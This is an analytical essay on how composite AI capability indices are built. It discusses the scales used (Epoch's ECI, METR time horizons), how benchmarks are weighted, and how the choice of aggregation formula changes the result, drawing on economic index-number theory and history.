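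The essay then argues that the ECI's steps are equal only if every benchmark has an S-curve of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. A rise from 50% to 75% must represent the same gain in capability as a rise from 90% to just over 96%, on a coding test and a chess test alike. Without that assumption, the method can only rank the models. A compiler could instead build an index only from benchmarks with equal slopes. This would give a true interval scale, but it would measure the log-odds of answering benchmark questions, not capability. The author concedes that the choice of curve matters little for the broad shape of the graph, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple ranks.

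Epoch AI calls its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) linear, in the sense that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. When the index came out, for example, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

Epoch AI has some evidence that the scale is sensible. Its rankings broadly match users' experience of the models, and the best models followed a roughly straight line over time even though the method did not use dates. Capability on the original scale also predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, but this fit can't show whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. The one direct check against how impressive people found the advances went badly. The framework made the jump from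 GPT-4 to GPT-5 possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people found the later jump less impressive. Epoch AI suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump seem smaller, or that sparse data had made the older estimates unreliable.

Some conclusions hold even if the steps on the scale are uneven. If the ECI scale were stretched smoothly so that points near the top counted for more, a gradual speed-up could appear or disappear. But a sudden change of pace would stay at the same date, and the ratio of the pace just after it to the pace just before would not change, because the stretching affects both equally. A compiler can therefore conclude more from an abrupt break in the ECI than from a gentle curve, provided the tests did not change at the same time. The essay suggests that they did in 2024.

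### Minutes, doublings and logarithms

The time horizon seems to escape these problems, because minutes have a true zero. The essay challenges this by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, this upgrade added more capability than all earlier AI research combined (426 minutes compared with 293).

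These numbers are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 40% when the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, are excluded, while other models' horizons hardly change. The gain would then be about 138 minutes. At an 80% success rate, according to the essay, the upgrade is only 40% as large as all earlier progress combined. But any steady doubling produces the same odd result. If the horizon doubles every six months, the latest seven months will always have added more minutes than all previous history.

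On a linear scale, the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more to the time horizon than all the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade is worth 1.3 doublings and the earlier progress about 13 to 15, given that GPT-2's horizon was somewhere between half a second and 3 seconds. The essay finds that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the simple share of METR's tasks that a model completes, at about 6 percentage points per doubling.

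The author suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons comes from people and not from AI. The time a person needs may grow exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and that person's ability. A student may need weeks for an exercise that a mathematician finishes in an hour, without being hundreds of times less able. Research on response times in human testing fits this, as does METR's experience that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals on tasks drawn from METR's code. If so, steady growth in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons, and the logarithm of the horizon would be the better scale.

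The essay does not insist on a logarithmic scale. Since work takes time, handling tasks twice as long may be a fair meaning of "twice as capable", and human impressions may themselves be roughly logarithmic, as hearing is with loudness. The data fit either scale, but the growth figures differ greatly. Measured by task length, capability grows by a constant percentage each year, while on a logarithmic scale it grows by a constant number of steps, which is a falling percentage.

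### METR's case for time

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein explains that the time horizon was meant to provide a y-axis that could cover many years, since ordinary benchmarks span too narrow a range of difficulty. METR never offered it as a measure of general capability. The researchers could have used people's ratings of difficulty or the share of people who succeed, but Rein thinks those mainly capture how much expertise a task needs, which other benchmarks already cover. Failures are also hard to interpret, because people give up when they are bored or happen not to know a particular tool. A successful attempt is more objective, since it shows that somebody can do the task in that time.

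The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying 67 by 34 and solving an easy differential equation may both take a few minutes for people who know how, yet the second seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models could already solve Olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, while failing at errands not much harder than booking a flight, and task length may be a closer measure of whatever they lack.

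The unit has a definite meaning, though a narrower one than headlines suggest. In a clarification published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors stresses that the horizon measures the serial human labor a model can replace, not the time it can work alone. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. METR means work that must be done in sequence, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals the next fault. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

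One advantage of the horizon is that it has a true zero, so its growth rate can be right even if every horizon is off by the same factor. METR averages people's completion times with the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would make the times about 25% longer. If that applied equally to short and long tasks, every horizon would rise by 25% and the doubling time would not change. This is why the METR author trusts the long-run trend, a doubling every six or seven months, more than any one model's horizon. The advantage would shrink if METR had misjudged the times for long tasks more than for short ones, and most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

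METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls with task length along a logistic curve, which can also produce strange results. The essay reports that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it passes 50% at a shorter task length. According to METR, reasonable alternatives to the curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

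METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways. In other fields, horizons can be 40 to 100 times shorter, as for computer tasks that depend on vision, or only about two minutes, as for making coffee in the real world. Time is thus a ratio scale only for the length of software tasks.

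### Money as the least bad measure

After rejecting the other scales, the essay settles on economic measures as the least bad. The price customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Dollar amounts have a true zero, and people already know why they matter. People also understand why a doubling of unemployment is important, but it is far from clear what an ECI of 300 would mean.

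Money is a poor guide to difficulty, however. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, a result the METR author still can't explain. Economic effects also arrive late and depend on many things besides the models. As horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's estimates of the effect on programmers' speed ranged from a loss of about 20% to a gain of about 20%. The essay also acknowledges that economic totals have index number problems of their own.

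## Choosing the weights

Once each field has a scale, index makers can express its progress as a growth factor. If task lengths quadruple in coding and stay the same in visual work, the factors are 4 and 1. The weights determine how much each factor counts. Economists base their weights on what people spend. There are no spending figures for each AI field, so index makers use equal shares, a statistical fit or the wages people earn for similar work.

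### Why economists weight by spending

A shopper who has divided a budget sensibly gets the same benefit from the last dollar spent on each good. If one more dollar on coffee would please her more than her last dollar on tea, she would move that dollar from tea to coffee. Observable relative prices are therefore evidence of relative worth, even though the benefit itself can't be observed directly.

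Spending weights follow from this. Let b be the benefit of one more unit of a good. When quantities change a little, the total benefit changes by the sum of b × Δq over all the goods. Since b is proportional to the price, we can put p in its place and divide by total spending:

growth in real consumption = Σ (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If a household spends 10% of its money on coffee and drinks 5% more of it, its real consumption rises by 0.5%.

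The argument requires that buyers know what they are getting, pay for it themselves and can buy a little more or less at the going price. A patient whose insurer pays the bill meets none of these conditions very well. The change must also be small, because a price shows only what the next unit is worth. Fenoaltea (2019), in *Of economics and statistics*, points out that the same glass of water can be worth either nothing or more than its weight in diamonds, depending on how scarce water is.

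### Gerschenkron's machines

Over long periods, the choice of which year's prices to use can affect measured growth more than any error in the data. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron showed this in 1951 in a study of Soviet machinery. He examined American machinery in similar detail, and those figures are his most striking. *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* (Dikhanov, 1999) quotes them. Between 1899 and 1939, American machinery output grew about fifteenfold at 1899 prices, or 7.1% a year, but only doubled at 1939 prices, or 1.7% a year.

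Gerschenkron valued Soviet machinery at 1939 American prices and found that output in 1937 was 5.25 times its 1927/28 level. The official Soviet index, which used 1926/27 prices, showed an elevenfold rise. The two indexes differ in more than their weights, because the official one also included military goods and valued new products in an unusual way. Richard Moorsteen later made a cleaner comparison by valuing the same civilian machines at three sets of prices. *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison, 2000) collects the results.

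| Soviet machinery output in 1937 | Prices used | 1927/28 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Official index | 1926/27 | 1,100 |
| Gerschenkron | 1939, US dollars | 525 |
| Moorsteen | 1928 | 1,792 |
| Moorsteen | 1937 | 889 |
| Moorsteen | 1955 | 550 |

Tractors and motor vehicles explain much of the gap. They made up 1% of the value of Soviet machinery in 1928 and 37% in 1937, while their prices fell by more than half. An index at 1928 prices values each new tractor at the old, high price. Using early prices gives faster growth whenever output shifts towards goods that are getting cheaper, which economists call the Gerschenkron effect.

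Gerschenkron thought the two answers should stand side by side "rather than disguised by some mode of averaging it". Harrison does average them, and the Fisher index of Moorsteen's figures shows output rising nearly thirteenfold by 1937. That is more than the official index shows, although many Western scholars had assumed that the official figures were inflated and the lowest estimate was the safest. A low growth figure can depend on its weights as much as a high one can.

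The effect can appear within ten years. Dikhanov gives the growth of American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987 as 4.7% a year at 1977 prices and 1.6% a year at 1987 prices.

Fenoaltea thinks both kinds of figure are wrong. He imagines hunters who catch 100 beavers worth $2 each and 200 deer worth $1 each. They learn to catch beavers in half the time, so the beaver catch doubles to 200 and the price of a beaver halves to $1. Total output has grown by 50% at the early prices and by 33% at the late ones. But the beaver industry still employs the same people, and its catch buys the same amount of everything else, so Fenoaltea says its real product has not grown.

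His measure is useful for finding how large an industry is within an economy, but it suits a capability index badly because an AI model that can do twice as much coding has improved even if the price of code halves. The example does show why a capability figure can rise steeply while AI companies' revenue from the same work stays flat.

### Equal shares

Artificial Analysis gives each of its four categories 25% of the Intelligence Index, but it does not divide the categories evenly.

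| Category | Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific command-line tasks) | 15% |
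| | CritPt v2, hard subset (research problems) | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge, less credit for made-up answers) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond (difficult questions in many subjects) | 10% |

Equal weights are easy to explain and check. They need no data on wages or customers, and they make it harder to suspect the compiler of favoring one company's strengths. They also stay the same from model to model within a version of the index, so a rise can only come from the scores. They are a reasonable starting point for a compiler with no good evidence about which field matters more.

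But equal shares depend on how the categories are divided. If Artificial Analysis merged science with general knowledge and again weighted each category equally, coding's share would rise from 25% to 33%. Categories can also overlap. Terminal-Bench-Science counts as science, but models do its tasks on a command line, as they do in Terminal-Bench 4.0. These two benchmarks and FrontierCode make up 40% of the index, so software skill probably counts for more than the 25% assigned to coding.

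Leaving a field out of an index gives it a weight of zero. Artificial Analysis also tests models on legal work, visual reasoning and languages other than English, but reports those results separately from its index. A model could get much better at reading charts and diagrams and gain only a little on the index, through the few tests that include images.

### Weights from a statistical fit

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no list of weights, but some benchmarks still count for more than others. As set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit estimates a slope and a level of noise for each benchmark. A benchmark has more influence on a model's ECI if a small change in capability would move its score a long way compared with the noise. Working from the published equations, its influence is roughly proportional to

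α² × μ(1 − μ) / σ²

where α is the benchmark's slope, μ is the score the fit expects from the model and σ is the benchmark's noise.

ARC-AGI's slope (0.21) is about 2.6 times WeirdML's (0.08). The formula squares the slope, so for a model that should score 50% on both, ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles have about seven times as much influence as WeirdML's machine-learning problems if the noise is the same. A benchmark's influence also falls as it becomes easy. It counts about a third as much for a model that should score 90%, and about a twelfth as much for one that should score 98%, as it does for one that should score 50%. The weights therefore move from old tests to harder ones without anybody revising them.

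This method extracts information well from scattered results. It reduces the influence of noisy tests and of tests that nearly every model passes, and it works even when models have taken different tests. It has also worked well in educational testing, where the aim is to rank students fairly.

Weighting benchmarks by how sharply they separate models ignores importance, since a benchmark of puzzles can separate models sharply even if no customer would pay for the answers. Fields with more benchmarks also get more weight, because each benchmark enters the fit as a separate piece of evidence. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks between them, to 1,016 American occupations. The tasks were concentrated in programming, while most jobs and most economic value were elsewhere. An index that uses whatever benchmarks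 exist will therefore favor the fields that interest the people who build them.

How much the choice of weights matters depends on whether one general ability underlies all the scores. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves that open, because AI companies may be working on many fields at once, for example by buying training data for each. The weights hardly matter if there is a general ability, but if companies are improving each field separately, the index's growth depends on which fields get the most weight.

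### Weights from wages and output

A compiler can also weight each kind of work by how much the economy pays for it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. Workers in these 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year.

These figures determine which occupations are in the basket, but they do not by themselves make the results a wage-weighted average. The public set has 220 tasks, an average of five per occupation, so a simple average over the tasks counts a small occupation about as much as a large one. To get wage weights, the compiler has to average within each occupation first and then weight each occupation's average by its total pay.

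Job titles are a poor guide to fields such as coding. Software developers also spend time in meetings, and statisticians write code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) gets around this by calculating the pay that goes to programming in each occupation:

annual wage × number of workers × Σ (share of time on a task × share of the task that is programming)

The sum runs over the tasks in the occupation, and a language model estimates how much of each task is programming. Suppose a country has 1,000 developers who earn $120,000 and spend half their time on code, and 10,000 analysts who earn $80,000 and spend a tenth of their time on it. The developers' coding is worth $60 million, and the analysts' coding is worth $80 million. A weight that used only the developers' pay would miss more than half of the coding's value.

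Wage weights have a clear meaning, and AI companies can't easily influence them. They also give weight to fields where AI is still bad. But they give no weight to unpaid work, and a basket limited to digital jobs leaves out physical work too. Adding tasks to the basket can also make it less representative of the economy. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 new tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, but notes that the new set is not a GDP-weighted sample.

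AI can also change wages. If models make coding cheap and programmers' pay falls, coding will lose weight because AI became good at it, and the choice between early and late wages will matter as it did for tractors. *JobBench* (2026) objects that benchmarks chosen by economic value are about replacing workers, and starts instead with the work people would like to hand over. That could be a better guide for designing a product, but tasks people hate may make up very little of the economy.

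### One year, three sets of weights

Suppose that over a year the length of task AI can handle quadruples in coding, doubles in data analysis and stays the same in visual work. Suppose also that coding accounts for 20% of the wages paid in these fields and 70% of AI use, data analysis for 30% of wages and 25% of use, and visual work for 50% of wages and 5% of use. These numbers are invented, but a gap of this kind between wages and usage is plausible.

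The weighted geometric mean raises each growth factor to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With wage weights:

4^0.2 × 2^0.3 × 1^0.5 = 1.32 × 1.23 × 1 = 1.62

| Weights | Coding | Data analysis | Visual work | Growth in a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 20% | 30% | 50% | 62% | 17 months |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 12 months |
| Usage | 70% | 25% | 5% | 214% | 7 months |

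The three compilers agree on how the models changed and differ only in the weights they use. Coding doubled twice, data analysis doubled once and visual work did not change, so the number of doublings in the index is twice the weight on coding plus the weight on data analysis. That gives 0.7 doublings with wage weights, 1 with equal weights and 1.65 with usage weights. Moving ten percentage points of weight from visual work to coding adds 0.2 doublings, which makes the growth factor about 15% larger.

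The equal-weights figure is no more neutral than the others, because it depends on how the compiler divides capability into fields. If the compiler splits coding into writing new programs and fixing old ones, and both improved 4-fold, there are four fields weighted 25% each. The index then rises by 1.25 doublings, and growth is 138% instead of 100%, even though the underlying improvements are the same.

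Which figure to use depends on the question. An economist who wants to know how fast AI is improving at the work people are paid to do would choose 62%. That figure is low because half of that pay goes to visual work, where AI did not improve. The 214% figure describes the experience of current users, who mostly write code. Anyone who publishes one of these figures should also publish the growth in each field, so that readers with other questions can apply their own weights.

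### The price of a year of life

Some indexes outside AI also lack prices to use as weights. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published its Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990, combining life expectancy, education and income per person into one number for each country. No market trades years of life expectancy for schooling, so the UNDP has to choose the weights by judgment.

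Martin Ravallion, who was head of research at the World Bank, argued that any such index contains prices whether or not its makers set them. The price of a year of life expectancy, for example, is the extra income needed to bring the index back to where it was after that year is lost. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated this price for the version of the HDI introduced in 2010. A year of life was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest ones. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person a year and shortened lives by a year would therefore raise its HDI.

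Nobody at the United Nations chose that price. It came from the formula, which since 2010 has been a geometric mean of the three parts. The income part uses the logarithm of income and starts at zero at some lowest income Y₀, and the life part starts at zero at some lowest life expectancy L₀. With equal weights on the parts, the value of an extra year works out as

Y × ln(Y / Y₀) / (L − L₀)

where Y is income and L is life expectancy. In a very poor country Y is close to Y₀, so the logarithm is close to zero and a year of life is worth almost nothing. Where the scale begins therefore acts as a weight, even though the three parts officially count the same.

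Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the United Nations office that produces the HDI, defended the index against Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi of New York University's Development Research Institute, who had drawn on Ravallion's work. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), published on the institute's site, he argued that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. In his view, the low figure for poor countries shows only that a little more income raises capabilities a great deal there and very little in rich countries. He argued that the trade-offs do not represent the value of a life, because societies care about more than capabilities.

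In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) found this inconsistent. Rodríguez had agreed that the old HDI was flawed because it let one part make up for another at a constant rate, which is itself a complaint about trade-offs. Ravallion's argument is stronger, because anyone who uses the index to judge a policy is using its trade-offs, whatever its makers say they mean.

His preferred alternative is an index developed by Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* (Zambrano, 2017) finds that this index makes more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* reports that the competing methods mostly rank countries alike.

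That agreement is less reassuring for AI than it sounds. A model that beats another in every field will rank above it under any positive weights, so leaderboards with different weights can produce the same ranking but different growth rates. The three compilers above, for example, would all put this year's model ahead of last year's.

Ravallion's method also works on the Artificial Analysis index. Solving one more problem raises the index, on a scale from 0 to 100, by the benchmark's weight divided by its number of problems.

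| One more task solved on | Tasks | Weight | Gain in index | Worth in HLE-Diamond questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 10% | 0.25 | 25 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | 0.21 | 21 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 0.15 | 15 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | 0.05 | 5 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 | 1 |

A research problem on CritPt may well deserve to count as much as 25 difficult exam questions. It is less obvious that a scientific task on the command line should count four times as much as a question that requires reading a long professional document. Accepting the weights means accepting both of these ratios.

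### Could usage supply market weights?

Spending on AI is a natural source of weights. If half of all spending on AI went to coding, coding would get half the weight, just as a price index weights bread by its share of household spending.

The available evidence on use is indirect. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) looked at how people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, set up their AI agents. Its index scores how closely the agents' skills match the tasks of each occupation. Computer programmers rank first with 0.191, management analysts are third with 0.185, and roofers and surgeons are near the bottom. But the scores measure similarity, not shares of use or spending, and a sample from GitHub will contain many programmers.

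Even with better data, prices would still be a problem. Many customers pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra request costs them nothing and they may keep asking until the answers are worth almost nothing. This makes the number of requests a poor measure of value. Business customers often pay by the token, so their spending depends heavily on how much text a job uses. Suppose fixing a bug uses $5 of tokens and checking a contract uses 25 cents, and each saves the customer $50. Spending weights count the bug fix 20 times as much as the contract check. That is correct for calculating how much customers save if tokens become 10% cheaper, but wrong for calculating what they gain when a model succeeds at a job it used to fail, since both successes are worth about $50. In Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task, so the AI should not be credited with the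 value of the whole task either.

People also shift their use of AI toward the fields where it has improved most, which reverses the Gerschenkron effect. Late prices gave slower growth for machinery, whereas late usage shares give faster growth when used as weights in a geometric mean. If use was evenly split between the three fields at the start of the year and 70/25/5 by the end, the starting weights would show growth of 100% and the final ones 214%. A compiler who always takes the latest usage data will therefore tend to report faster growth.

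For the same reason, usage weights are slow to reflect a breakthrough in a field where AI has been little used. Suppose that in the following year task lengths increase eightfold in visual work and don't change in the other two fields. The index grows by 11% with the usage weights, which put 5% on visual work, and by 183% with the wage weights.

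## Choosing the formula and allowing for substitution

The three compilers in the last example used different weights, but they all chose to combine coding, data analysis and visual work with a weighted geometric mean. A compiler who keeps the wage weights and changes only the formula can get any growth figure from zero to 90%. The formula determines how far progress in one field can make up for a lack of progress in another, which economists call substitution.

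### Coffee and tea

Suppose a household spends $10 a week on coffee and $10 on tea, and the price of coffee doubles. The same basket now costs $30 instead of $20, so a fixed-basket price index shows inflation of 50%. But the household will probably drink more tea. If it can be as well off as before for $28.28, its cost of living has risen by 41%. The nine-point difference is substitution bias, the error from holding the basket fixed when relative prices change and people change what they buy.

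The size of the bias depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If coffee becomes 1% more expensive relative to tea, the household's coffee drinking falls by about σ percent relative to its tea drinking. A household with σ = 0 always drinks the two in the same proportion. With σ = 1 it keeps spending half its money on each, and with an infinite σ it doesn't care which it drinks. If σ is the same at all prices, the true price index is

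(Σ s × p^(1 − σ))^(1 / (1 − σ))

where p is each good's price relative and s is its share of spending in the earlier period. At σ = 1 the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean.

| σ | True rise in the cost of living | Overstatement by the fixed basket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 0.6 | 45% | 5 points |
| 1 | 41% | 9 points |
| 2 | 33% | 17 points |
| Infinite | 0% | 50 points |

### Capabilities reverse the problem

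For AI the compiler starts from changes in capability, which take the place of quantities. The matching formula for quantity relatives r and earlier-period weights s is

growth factor = (Σ s × r^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

When the fields are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), the formula is an ordinary weighted average. At σ = 1 it is the weighted geometric mean, and at σ = 0.5 it is the weighted harmonic mean. As σ approaches zero, the result approaches the smallest growth factor.

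In the example, task lengths quadrupled in coding (wage weight 20%), doubled in data analysis (30%) and stayed the same in visual work (50%). With σ = 0.5, the sum is 0.2/4 + 0.3/2 + 0.5/1 = 0.70, and the growth factor is 1/0.70, or 1.43.

| σ | Kind of average | Growth with wage weights | Growth with usage weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Arithmetic | 90% | 235% |
| 1 | Geometric | 62% | 214% |
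| 0.5 | Harmonic | 43% | 186% |
| 0.3 | Between harmonic and minimum | 27% | 142% |
| 0 | Slowest field only | 0% | 0% |

For given price changes, a fixed basket is exact when substitution is impossible, and its error grows as substitution gets easier. A fixed-weight average of capabilities therefore has the opposite pattern, since it is exact when substitution is perfect and its error, for given capability changes, grows as substitution gets harder. A household can avoid expensive coffee by buying tea, but it can't turn an AI model's surplus coding ability into visual ability.

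The Artificial Analysis index is a fixed-weight average, so it treats its benchmarks as perfect substitutes. A gain on coding tests can fully offset a loss on science tests.

The formula matters here because the fields grew at very different rates. If the three fields had grown by 4%, 2% and 1%, any σ of 0.3 or more would have given overall growth of 1.9%. Price statisticians often work with changes of that size, but AI index makers rarely do.

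The formula also penalizes slow growth rather than low ability. Suppose a fourth field is chess, where computers have long been better than any person. If models made no further progress in chess, an index with a low σ would treat it as a bottleneck, even though better chess would help nobody. Economists avoid this problem because a plentiful good has a low price and therefore a small weight. Weights based on wages don't fall just because AI already has more than enough ability.

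### Superlative indices

Price statisticians rarely know σ, but they can allow for substitution without it by using a superlative index. *Exact and superlative index numbers* (Diewert, 1976) defines this term, which Irving Fisher had used more loosely, as an index that exactly equals the true index for some description of buyers' preferences flexible enough to approximate almost any other description closely. The Fisher index qualifies, as does the Törnqvist index, a geometric mean that weights each item by the average of its spending shares in the two periods.

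The compiler can use these indices without estimating σ because buyers' later spending already reflects how much they substituted. If the coffee drinkers have σ = 1, they still spend half their money on each drink after the price rise. The Laspeyres price index is then 1.5, the Paasche is 1.33, and the Fisher is 1.41, which is exactly right. If they don't substitute at all, two-thirds of their spending goes to coffee, and all three indices are 1.5. With σ = 2, coffee's share falls to a third and the Fisher index shows a rise of 34%, against a true rise of 33%.

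The preferences for which the Fisher index is exact have N(N + 1)/2 parameters for N goods, or 20,100 for 200 goods. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) points out that the compiler needs none of them, only the prices and quantities in both periods. The method assumes that buyers get the most they can for their money and that their tastes stay the same. The approximation is best when the two periods are fairly close together.

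Spending data arrive late, so statisticians sometimes need to assume a value of σ in the meantime. The United States publishes a chained consumer price index, which allows for substitution. Its final version is a Törnqvist index that comes out about a year after the first estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving initial estimates of the Chained Consumer Price Index* (2018) explains that the agency assumed σ = 1 in its early estimates until the end of 2014 and has assumed σ = 0.6 since January 2015.

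The agency got 0.6 by comparing changes in spending shares with changes in prices. Earlier month-by-month estimates of the best value had ranged from 0.06 to 2.78, but pooling several two-year periods gave a steady 0.56 to 0.60. In tests on data up to 2012, the new formula cut the average error in the early estimate of 12-month inflation from 0.20 to 0.13 percentage points. Slides from the Bureau of Labor Statistics still raise doubts that one value holds through shocks such as the COVID pandemic.

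AI index makers lack the separate prices and spending data that make this possible. They could still put usage shares into a Törnqvist index, which would show growth of 151% if use shifted during the year from an even split to 70/25/5, as in the earlier example. But usage shares count requests, not spending, so the index would use a superlative formula without the data that justify calling it superlative. Index makers would also have no later figure against which to check a guess at σ.

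### Weak links

Economists who study automation usually assume that σ is low. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats the economy as a large set of tasks that people or machines can do. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, but σ between tasks is only 0.3. Every task is therefore a weak link, because even infinite output from most tasks leaves total output finite, limited by the remaining tasks.

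The three-field example shows how strong this assumption is. At σ = 0.3 with wage weights, growth is 27%, and it would have been 28% if coding had improved infinitely instead of fourfold.

Jones and Tonetti's evidence for a low σ includes estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labor, which are mostly below one. A review of many studies put the average at 0.3, and more recent work gives values between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures should be upper bounds on σ, because when machines get cheaper, firms also give them new tasks, which adds to the measured substitution.

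Their other evidence is the share of American business income that goes to owners of computers and related equipment. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. The falling share suggests firms needed other inputs to go with it.

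Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have been lost if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving at the actual rate. This is an argument for paying close attention, in an AI index, to fields that models are only starting to enter.

Their simulations of the future depend heavily on how fast the remaining weak links disappear. If AI continues past patterns, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

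Several writers expect faster growth. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented in a talk, because its author expects automation to come sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey objects that new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers, which could grow much faster than the human workforce.

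Other models support parts of this case. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, capital flows towards those with little data, helping them catch up. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

Most of these objections concern how long the weak links will last and don't dispute the low value of σ. The distinction is useful for building an index because the formula only has to describe how the fields combine. If AI companies work hard on a lagging field, its growth factor will rise, and the index will reflect that.

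It is less clear that a σ estimated for the economy applies to the abilities of one model. People use AI more in the fields where it has improved most, which seems to suggest a higher σ. But that shift is mostly between people and machines within a task, where Jones and Tonetti also assume easy substitution. It is weak evidence on whether better coding can make up for poor visual work.

How much a model's weakness matters depends largely on who does the rest of the job. If a model is good at analysis but bad at charts, its user can draw the charts and lose only the time that takes. If the model has to deliver the finished report by itself, bad charts may ruin it.

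### Computers that each seem slower than the other

Computer engineers argued about the same formulas in the 1980s, when they needed one figure for a machine's speed on several programs. They usually divided each machine's times by those of a reference machine and averaged the results. In 1986 Fleming and Wallace warned in *How not to lie with statistics* that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and they recommended the geometric mean.

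*Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988), a later reply, shows the problem by comparing three computers on two programs of 100 million operations each. The mean speeds below are in millions of operations per second.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Time on program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 20 seconds |
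| Total time | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 2 takes 10 times as long as Computer 1 on the first program and a tenth as long on the second. The arithmetic mean of these ratios is 5.05, so Computer 2 seems about five times slower. But with Computer 2 as the reference, the same calculation makes Computer 1 seem about five times slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

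Smith agreed that the geometric mean is consistent, but called it "consistently wrong". This mean rates Computers 1 and 2 as equal, although Computer 2 finishes the two programs in about a ninth of the time. The harmonic mean of the speeds gives the right comparison, because it equals the total number of operations divided by the total time. It also agrees with Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. If both programs start at a speed of 1 and the second speeds up without limit, the total time approaches half its original value, and the harmonic mean approaches 2.

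Smith's argument is stronger when the amount of each kind of work is known. Fleming and Wallace's advice is safer when those amounts are unknown or the scores have no common unit such as seconds, as is the case for most AI benchmarks.

The harmonic mean also has a direct use for AI. Suppose a report takes a worker 10 hours: two of coding, three of data analysis and five of visual work. If AI makes the coding four times as fast and the analysis twice as fast, the report takes 0.5 + 1.5 + 5 = 7 hours. The worker can produce 43% more reports, even though every report needs all three kinds of work in fixed proportions.

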